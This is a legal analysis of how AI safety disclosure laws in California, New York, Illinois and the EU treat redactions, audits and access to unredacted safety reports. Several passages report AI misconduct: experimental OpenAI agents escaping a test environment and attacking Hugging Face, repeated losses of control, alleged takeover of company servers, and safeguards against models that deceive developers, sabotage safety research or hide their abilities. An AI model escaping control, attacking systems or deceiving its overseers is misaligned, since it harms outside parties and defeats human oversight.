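| Misleading statements | Ban with no good-faith exemption | Ban with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version of SB 53 required developers to publish their reasoning in detail, so they would have needed to redact often, and each redaction would have been visible. By September the bill required only summaries, so developers could leave out most of the sensitive detail without a visible redaction. The bill had also dropped the audits, and the auditors were the only outsiders who would have had a right to read the full text.

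The cut in the maximum penalty is less simple than it looks. The July bill had four levels:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first one
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing violation with one
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk
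- up to $10 million for any later violation of that kind

The enacted law caps fines at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A company that knowingly labeled an embarrassing result a trade secret, without endangering anyone, would have faced at most $100,000 under the July text. It could now face $1 million, assuming that a report with an unjustified redaction is not a "compliant document" under the Act. However, ordinary overclaiming is now less likely to be discovered. The enacted law also dropped the 30-day correction period, which would not have helped this company because it acted knowingly. Business groups asked in September for 60 days to correct violations and did not get them. The reduction in the maximum fine from $10 million affected only repeat offenders who knowingly created serious danger.

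Industry groups objected even to having to explain redactions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued in July that publishing the "character and justification" of a redaction could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. In September the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that requiring developers to justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information at all. Legislators kept the requirement, but the move to summaries gave the groups much of what they wanted, because a developer doesn't have to justify leaving a secret out of its summary.

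The committee approved the September version by 12 votes to 1. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29 votes to 8.

### Secrets that matter for safety

Hattingh's main objection is that a genuine trade secret can also be the information outsiders most need, which would be a problem even if every developer redacted honestly. A general description of a safety test may not show how risky a model is, and a serious check may require databases or the model's weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter. In his view, the 2025 bills settled this conflict in advance in favor of secrecy. He finds that ironic because the expert report behind SB 53 had cited the tobacco industry's lack of transparency as a failure to avoid.

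Hattingh was writing about the July bill, which had more detailed requirements. His complaint about redactions is less pressing under the enacted text, because a company that only has to explain how it "approaches" testing can usually do so without revealing a secret. But the public learns no more. A company with an efficient safety test that any rival could copy, as in his example, would now probably describe it in one vague sentence, whereas the July bill might have led to a marked redaction.

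His other objection is that the law in effect presumes doubtful claims valid because nobody tests them. This objection applies fully to SB 53 as enacted. It is a prediction based on incentives, not evidence that AI companies overclaim, but the clause would make any overclaiming hard to detect.

Hattingh doubts that auditors would solve the problem, because the developer chooses them, their task is much wider than redactions, and they may lack the interest and expertise to gather the evidence and make the arguments needed to decide whether something is a trade secret. In California's abandoned audits, the auditor would have judged whether the developer followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge, but would have had no instruction to review the redactions. Hattingh would instead add a public-interest exception and let the state contest trade secret claims.

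### Secrets that belong to someone else

The trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets, but developers also hold other people's. They license data from publishers and hire outside testers, usually under non-disclosure agreements. Martinez, in a 2025 article for the *American University Business Law Review*, explains that a developer that wants to redact a supplier's secret would have to argue that the redaction is necessary "to comply with any federal or state law", relying on trade secret law or state contract law. It is unclear which justifications would be enough, or how much text the developer could cut.

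For example, a biology firm might lend a developer its private test questions under such an agreement. If the developer publishes one of them in its framework, the firm may sue for breach of contract. If the developer redacts the question and the Attorney General decides that no law required the redaction, the developer may face a penalty for publishing a noncompliant document.

Martinez finds a second problem in the reports that developers send to the state. Since the clause covers only published documents, developers presumably cannot redact these reports, which may contain a supplier's information. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but this exception may not cover optional disclosures under SB 53, such as an amended incident report. Martinez advises companies to add exceptions for SB 53 to their agreements, and perhaps a duty to notify the supplier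 before disclosing.

The Act's preference for summaries reduces this problem. The developer in the example can describe the test in general terms, without printing a test question or naming the firm. The risk is greatest for a company that wants to publish more than the minimum, because a supplier's secrets are likely to be in the additional detail.

### The case for the clause

The best argument for the clause is that it adds a duty to disclose redactions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card omits the model's size and compute without saying so, and no law requires the company to mention them. But within the documents that SB 53 requires, a developer that removes text must now say so and give one of five permitted reasons. A false reason can lead to a fine. Some lawyers evidently take this seriously, since the law firm ZwillGen warns companies against redacting so much that their disclosures lose their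 value.

Requiring approval before publication would delay either the report or the model, and the state would need reviewers who could tell a real secret from a technique that every large laboratory already uses. A central archive of unredacted reports would also attract spies and criminals, while leaving the full text with the developer means fewer copies to steal. The business groups made a similar point about the confidential summaries, warning that the Office of Emergency Services would need "ironclad safeguards".

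Strict limits on redaction could also lead companies to publish less. Nearly everything in a long system card goes beyond what SB 53 requires, so a company that feared a dispute over each redaction could write a shorter card. A company that can rely on its right to redact can instead include a sensitive section and remove a few sentences from it.

The clause also had political reasons. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so legislators had good reason to expect him to veto another strict bill. At the September hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener called SB 53 "very light touch" and cited the right to redact trade secrets as one of its protections for innovation. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety disclosures. A law that forced companies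 to reveal trade secrets would also have risked a constitutional challenge.

SB 53 is a light law and may not change much. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". That makes the law easy to comply with, and its benefit is mostly that it stops companies from cutting back on these practices.

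These arguments justify the lack of prior approval and of a state archive, but they are a much weaker case for leaving out a power to request the full text. Such a power would not delay any release, and the developer would keep the only copies until an official had a reason to ask. The Attorney General may be able to obtain the text through the office's general investigative powers, but SB 53 provides no procedure for this, and the office would first need some reason to suspect a passage it had never read.

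## What developers have published under SB 53, and who checks it

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. During its first year, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the Act, and the Attorney General sued OpenAI under older laws. Neither dispute was about a redaction in a published report. The closest California has come to a dispute over redactions was during the state's investigation of OpenAI, when the company answered subpoenas partly with redacted copies of its correspondence.

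### The frameworks and release reports

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in the weeks before the Act took effect. The framework covers the risks that models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage work, or escape control. It also covers how the company rates models' abilities in tiers, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic did not mention any redactions when it announced the framework. The Act lets a company write its framework in such general terms that it has little to redact.

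At first, readers could view the framework on Anthropic's compliance website but could not easily download it or copy the text. This was probably lawful, because the Act requires conspicuous publication but has no rule about file formats. However, it made it harder to compare versions line by line, which is how researchers found the unannounced changes in other safety frameworks.

Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, so Anthropic can be fined for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, but probably not for breaking the same promise in the voluntary policy, unless the promise amounts to a misleading statement. Anthropic could probably also cut a paragraph from the voluntary policy without marking the omission.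 It issues its risk reports under that policy, so SB 53's redaction clause may not cover the redactions in them.

Developers have more to withhold from release reports because these describe particular tests. When OpenAI withheld product names and biological scenarios from the GPT-6 Astra card, it explained the omissions in sentences rather than marking them with brackets or black bars. Readers learn what kind of information is missing and why, which is roughly what the clause requires.

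OpenAI's account of its safeguards in the same card is harder to classify, because OpenAI shortened it from an internal report without marking the cuts. If the card is a redacted copy of that report, the clause arguably requires OpenAI to describe what it removed. If the card is a summary, the clause does not apply, because the Act requires only a summary. OpenAI would presumably choose the second reading, and the wording of the Act supports it.

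### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the Act came about five weeks after it took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first to reach the framework's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. For models at that level, the framework required special safeguards against an AI that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

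OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company argued the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also said the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, though it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

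The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

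The group could make its case because OpenAI had published both the promise and the risk rating. If OpenAI had redacted the passage on safeguards from its framework, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the release. They could not settle the part of the dispute about the model's autonomy, where OpenAI relied on internal judgments that the public could not examine. OpenAI could keep those judgments private without redacting them, because a transparency report only has to summarize. OpenAI also did not have to mark or justify the ambiguity in its framework.

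The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the model is publicly known.

### Penalties, tips and subpoenas

The Act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a smaller share for larger companies.

The Act doesn't say how to count violations. If a transparency report contained 12 redactions that the company couldn't justify, a court could count one violation or 12. The Act penalizes the failure to publish a "compliant document", which suggests one violation and a maximum penalty of $1 million. The Attorney General could argue that the Act requires a justification for each redaction, so there are 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million.

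Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, so private lawyers have few options. Someone might try to sue over a breach of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, and it is hard to see how a reader could lose money because a paragraph was deleted from a safety report.

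An employee protected by the Act's whistleblower rules is the person most likely to expose an improper redaction. An engineer on the risk team could report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority over her, and the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who uses it. A complaint through that channel might get the text restored without a fine.

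Lawyers or communications staff may decide on redactions, and they could fall outside the whistleblower protection because their job is not to manage safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who wants to report a redaction marked "trade secret" also needs to know some trade secret law, because she may be sure that the redacted result is embarrassing without being sure that it has no commercial value.

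After a tip, the Attorney General could subpoena the retained text. California lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents in their investigations and ask a court to enforce the demand. This power does not depend on SB 53. The company may resist, as the state says OpenAI did in 2026.

### The state's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

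SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but officials concluded that this incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's servers without injuring anyone can fail to meet either condition.

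In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Around the same time, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Neither statement mentioned redactions.

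Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He announced the suit in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's title page lists the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law as the grounds, but not SB 53.

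Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble SB 53 offenses. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The older laws may suit the state better. They allow a court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't require the state to prove intent to deceive, and it has no exemption like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith.

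OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas are the part of the case most relevant to redaction. Bonta complains that the company supplied some public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", which described selected incidents only in general terms. He also alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In that passage he does not describe what OpenAI removed or what reasons it gave. SB 53's redaction clause would not have required OpenAI to give reasons, because the clause applies to documents that a developer publishes.

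In response to the subpoenas, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure Bonta included in his complaint. By Bonta's account, OpenAI did not give enough detail for his office to work out what had gone wrong. If OpenAI can hold back that much during a formal investigation, the state would probably get less from an informal request for the full text of a redacted safety report.

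The complaint gives only one side. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that Bonta seemed to be singling out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Companies under investigation often redact the documents they hand over to protect customers or legal advice, and OpenAI may have made some of its cuts for those reasons.

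### Verification and the proposals for change

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had predicted this difficulty in a paper arguing that SB 53 would make a poor federal standard. ARI objected that the Act has no systematic way to verify what companies publish. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and probably to reach only fairly egregious cases. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

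The events of 2026 mostly support ARI's view. The Midas Project found its case by reading public documents, and the state began investigating OpenAI after an attack on another company. Neither route would work well for detecting unjustified redactions. Readers cannot compare a company's promise with the facts if the company has removed one of them, and an unjustified redaction has no outside victim to report it. It might go unnoticed until the five-year retention period ended.

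ARI also objects that the Act sets no minimum standard. It says a company could, for example, announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. Anthropic, which supported the Act, argues that companies can no longer abandon such commitments quietly. Both can be right, since the Act requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework and its reasons for the change, but doesn't prevent the change.

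In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view. They describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They call the Act a first step and want it to produce evidence for later laws. Their priorities for California are to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

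Their description fits the Act's ambitions better than its treatment of redactions, which the government has no routine means of verifying. But one choice they identify, how detailed frameworks should be, would greatly affect redactions. If California expected a framework to include the test score at which a company would delay a release, developers would have to publish the score or redact it and give a reason. The state would then need people able to judge those reasons. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic.

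In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also called for amendments to SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major AI laboratory to do so. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

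These changes would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because the agents were running on experimental models and harmed an outside company's systems without injuring anyone. However, OpenAI's definition does not seem to cover an agent that takes over OpenAI's own servers, as Bonta alleges some did. None of the changes Constantin describes concerns redactions or would give the state access to the full text of a published report.

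Wiener thinks SB 1047 was a better bill than SB 53, and he told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol without first needing an incident, a tip or a subpoena.

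## New York and Illinois: state access to unredacted text and outside audits

New York enacted a right for state officials to see developers' unredacted safety protocols, a power California gave up when SB 1047 failed, and then repealed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, it required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocols and show state officials the unredacted version on request. From the start, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, follows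 SB 53 closely and drops the officials' right to see the unredacted protocols.

Hattingh's comparison of the 2025 bills shows that Illinois would also have given its attorney general access to the unredacted text. The law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 leaves out that right and instead has a private auditor read the full text every year.

### The shared clause

The redaction clauses in two enacted laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act (2026), copy California's almost word for word. They keep the necessity test, the five grounds for redaction (trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws), the duty to describe and justify a redaction, and the five-year retention period. Both laws also use California's definition of a large developer.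 The main differences are in the provisions around the redaction clause.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Detail required in a framework | How the developer "handles" each subject, "in detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Outsiders with a right to the full text | None | The auditor |
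| Extra retention | None | Full audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Neither law is in force yet, so nobody has challenged a redaction under either.

New York requires more detail than Illinois, so companies may have more to redact there. A New York framework must describe in detail how the company sets the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. If the company doesn't want to publish those thresholds, it must visibly redact them and give a reason. In Illinois, as in California, it can describe its approach in a general sentence that needs no redaction. Most large developers will presumably publish one framework for the whole country, in which case the Illinois auditor will read the passages they redacted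 because of New York's wording.

The 2026 rewrite also narrowed the grounds for redaction in New York. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the 2025 text let developers withhold "confidential information" as well as trade secrets, and protected the privacy of employees and customers. A company can now remove a customer's conversation from a report only if a privacy law requires it.

### What New York officials can do

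The RAISE Act creates an office, DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), but it may grow because large developers must pay its running costs. It opened its registration portal for those developers on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, for which she was still hiring.

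The Act does not entitle DIGIT or the Attorney General to see redacted passages. DIGIT might be able to create such a right by regulation, though the Act can plausibly be read either way. It lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Developers must already post their redacted frameworks online, so requiring them to send in the same version would achieve little. A rule requiring the full version would make more sense, and the redaction clause would not prevent it because that clause covers only documents that a developer publishes. A company would answer that the legislature had just deleted the officials' right of access and was unlikely to have restored it through a list of examples.

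The constitutional risk of such a rule looks small because a company that files its framework with a regulator in confidence keeps its secret, which publication would destroy. Hattingh recounts a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a law on tobacco ingredients, but that law would have let a state publish them. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy even without an explicit promise.

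Confidentiality could also be a problem because the Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's public records law, but not frameworks. If DIGIT held an unredacted framework, a journalist could request it, and the developer would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. Outsiders would then have a way to test the trade secret claim, which they otherwise lack, but developers would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

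If James disagreed with a redaction, she could sue the developer for failing to publish a "compliant document". She would probably first need a subpoena to get the unredacted text, because the Act leaves her general powers intact but adds no procedure for obtaining it. A court would then have to decide whether the redaction was necessary, and the Act doesn't specify which side has to prove it. The Act's only remedy is a fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment cut the maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To get the text restored, James would have to use another law, such as the state's Executive Law, which allows injunctions against businesses that repeatedly act illegally.

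Large developers must send DIGIT confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. DIGIT can pass these summaries to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. If she receives one, her staff could compare it with the public report to see whether the company described the same danger differently, which may help her spot a doubtful redaction. SB 53 does not provide for this comparison.

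### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't create a register of approved auditors or a body to inspect their work, and a developer can hire the same firm year after year.

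The auditor has a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". For security, the developer can make the auditor read the documents on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and require confidentiality.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, so it covers redactions. An auditor would have to consider whether a redaction was necessary, whether the published explanation was adequate, and whether the company had kept the original. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor can also compare a published summary with the internal assessment behind it. This may be the more useful check, because a company can avoid the redaction clause by publishing a vague summary.

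The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. It does not have to list the redactions or state whether the missing text affects the developer's safety conclusions, as METR has done for some of Anthropic's reports.

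Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", which the developer makes itself. If the auditor criticizes a redaction, the developer could redact part of that criticism on any of the five grounds that applied. It would have to mark and justify the new redaction, and the next year's auditor could examine that too.

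The same redacted copy goes to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The Act also gives both offices access to the report "upon request", but "subject to the redactions permitted" by the redaction clause. Read literally, this lets them request a document they already have. The Attorney General could argue that the provision must add something, and that the Act's exemption of "any unredacted version" of an audit report in officials' possession from the state's Freedom of Information Act shows that the legislature expected them to hold fuller copies. The reference to permitted redactions makes this argument hard to win, so a subpoena looks safer.

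Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the Illinois Act, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the whole Act. The federal rules must include equivalent audits and incident reporting, but the Act does not require them to limit redactions. New York's version of this provision covers only incident reporting.

### A blacked-out biological test

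Suppose a developer tests whether its model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The internal protocol names the virus, lists 12 laboratory steps, and describes an unusual scoring method. Under the protocol, the company will add safeguards once novices using the model complete eight of the steps. The published framework replaces the whole passage with "[removed: biological test protocol; trade secret and public safety]".

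Public safety justifies redacting the name of the virus and probably the list of steps, and the scoring method may be a trade secret. Redacting the threshold of eight steps is harder to defend. Knowing it would not help anyone grow a virus and would give a rival little advantage, but outsiders need it to check whether the company keeps its promise.

In New York, a biologist could complain to James's office that no safety reason could justify hiding the entire protocol and that the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe its thresholds in detail. She could not sue, and the Act gives her no right to a reply. DIGIT could object only if it had adopted a rule giving it the full text or if it persuaded James to act. James could subpoena the protocol and ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million. A member of the company's risk team could tip off James, but would have to rely on the state's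 general labor law for protection because the Act has no whistleblower section.

In Illinois, the biologist would be no better off, but an employee on the risk team would have express protection and a state hotline to call. The main difference is that an auditor would read the protocol in 2028 without needing a complaint or a tip. The auditor could conclude that the company was entitled to remove the virus, the steps and the scoring method, but should have published the threshold. If the auditor considered the omission a material deviation, the audit report would have to explain it and could recommend restoring the threshold. The company could decline. The Attorney General could base a lawsuit on the auditor's finding, though perhaps without having the threshold.

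An auditor could also decide that one excessive redaction in a long framework was not material and leave it out of the report. If the auditor did include it, the company's public summary could mention only "minor recommendations on the presentation of our framework". And if the company had written its framework only to the Illinois standard, it might have left out the protocol and written "We test whether our models could help novices with dangerous biology", so the auditor would have had no redaction to examine.

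### Whether auditors can judge a secrecy claim

Hattingh, writing about the 2025 bills, doubted that auditors would have the interest or expertise to judge secrecy claims. His doubt mainly concerned ambiguous cases, and he accepted that audits might deter clearly unjustified redactions.

The enacted law does little to address auditors' conflicts of interest. The ban on contingent fees stops a developer from paying for a clean report, but auditors still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Few firms will have the necessary expertise, and losing one client could hurt them because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Auditors of listed companies have the same incentive, but in the United States a public board inspects their work. Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors.

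His doubt about expertise is weaker than it first appears. Whether information is a trade secret depends partly on what people in the field already know. A specialist in frontier model safety can judge that better than most government lawyers, especially after auditing several developers. An auditor who had seen three companies use the same scoring method would know it was no secret, even if confidentiality prevented them from explaining how they knew. Commercial value is harder to judge because the evidence would come almost entirely from the company.

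Many overbroad redactions raise no subtle legal question. In the example, the auditor only needs to see that a threshold is not a list of laboratory steps. Checking that the company kept the full text, or that a passage marked "cybersecurity" is actually about cybersecurity, is ordinary audit work that even an unenthusiastic auditor could do, and the lead auditor has to sign the report.

The strongest argument for audits is therefore that they happen regularly. The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. An annual audit takes place even if there has been no incident and no whistleblower has come forward. The prospect of an audit may matter more than the auditor's report, because a company lawyer tempted to label an embarrassing result a trade secret knows that an outsider will soon read it.

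Hattingh proposed a different procedure, in which the developer would submit its redactions and reasons to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the company could respond and suggest another way to disclose the information, and would then publish the corrected text. The decision would rest with an official who doesn't depend on the developer for a contract, but the office would need staff who understand AI safety, and New York has only begun to hire them. The two approaches would work well together. Illinois already makes developers pay for expert review, so it would only need to let its attorney general see the full audit report and the disputed passage.

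Neither approach would help if the threshold in the example were a genuine trade secret, because an Illinois auditor and a New York court would both have to accept the redaction. Hattingh's other proposal would cover that case by barring trade secret redactions of information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Developers could still withhold the name of the virus on safety grounds.

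## EU safety reports: a full version for the AI Office, a summary for the public

European officials routinely receive the kind of unredacted text that New York's officials lost the right to request. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice gives the AI Office its complete safety framework and a complete Model Report on each of its most capable models, then publishes summaries of these documents. The public is worse off than in California in one respect, because the developer can cut material from the summaries without marking the cuts or giving a reason.

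### Who may learn a secret under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

According to *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026), under Article 53 sensitive material goes to a narrow audience that must keep it confidential, while the public gets a summary of the training content. Several provisions protect secrets during this process.

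| Provision | What it protects | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | The developer's trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property | Companies that build products on its model |
| Articles 53(7) and 55(3) | Whatever the developer gives the authorities about its model and its risks | Disclosure by those authorities |
| Article 78 | Trade secrets and source code, along with investigations, security interests and classified information | Leaks by officials, outside experts and anyone else who helps to apply the Act |
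| Article 2(3) | The member states' control over national security | The Act itself |

Article 53(1)(b) is the only one of these that lets a developer withhold anything. The Act lists what companies building on a model should receive, including the number of parameters, but makes the whole list subject to trade secret protection. If a startup building a medical chatbot on an OpenAI model asked for the parameter count, OpenAI could reply that it is a trade secret. The startup could complain to the AI Office, which can get the number but would have to keep it confidential.

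Articles 53(7) and 55(3) require the authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, "including trade secrets". That rule only makes sense if developers hand their secrets over, so a developer cannot withhold a document from the AI Office because it contains a trade secret. It may have other grounds for refusing, and Madden, in *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, considers whether legal privilege is one. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects only advice from independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. If the same rule applies here, a memo about a model's dangers from an American company's in-house counsel would not be protected.

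Article 78's confidentiality rules make an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalists and people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they have finished with it. Article 78 also lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. In principle, a Model Report could therefore reach an American agency that has no right to demand it from the company.

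A 2001 EU regulation lets members of the public request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if release would harm public security. It can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. It has to release any parts that no exception covers, and an applicant who is refused can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue. A request for a whole Model Report would probably fail, but a request for a single item, such as the test score at which a company would delay releasing a model, would have a better chance. If officials refused, they would have to name the exception they relied on.

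The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers intact and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still meet its duties for the public product, and it cannot use the exclusion to justify deleting sensitive passages from its report.

### What the AI Office receives

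Under the Act alone, the AI Office would mostly have to ask for documents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has developers send the most important ones without being asked. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

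Signatories give the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to their framework and each update to it within five business days of internal approval. They must provide the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market, "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

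The exception covers any national security law "to which Signatories are subject", including non-European law. For example, American secrecy rules could cover details of the US government's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear weapons risks, and a Chinese signatory could cite Chinese law. But the law must require the redaction, so a company cannot remove a passage merely because it thinks the passage would interest foreign spies. The Code does not ask companies to describe redactions made under this exception, though the AI Office could demand an explanation.

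The chapter gives no exception for trade secrets, although it asks for information that companies guard closely and competitors would value highly. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. The Model Report must outline the techniques the company expects to use on the model over the next six months. It must also describe developments that change the risks. The Code's examples include new scaling laws (rules that predict how performance improves with size or computing power) and designs that make training much more efficient.

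The detailed content requirements also make it harder for developers to omit things. California lets a developer summarize its risk assessments, but a Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the test methods and scoring. It must also describe the limitations of each safeguard. For every relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's answers, so it cannot choose only the favorable ones.

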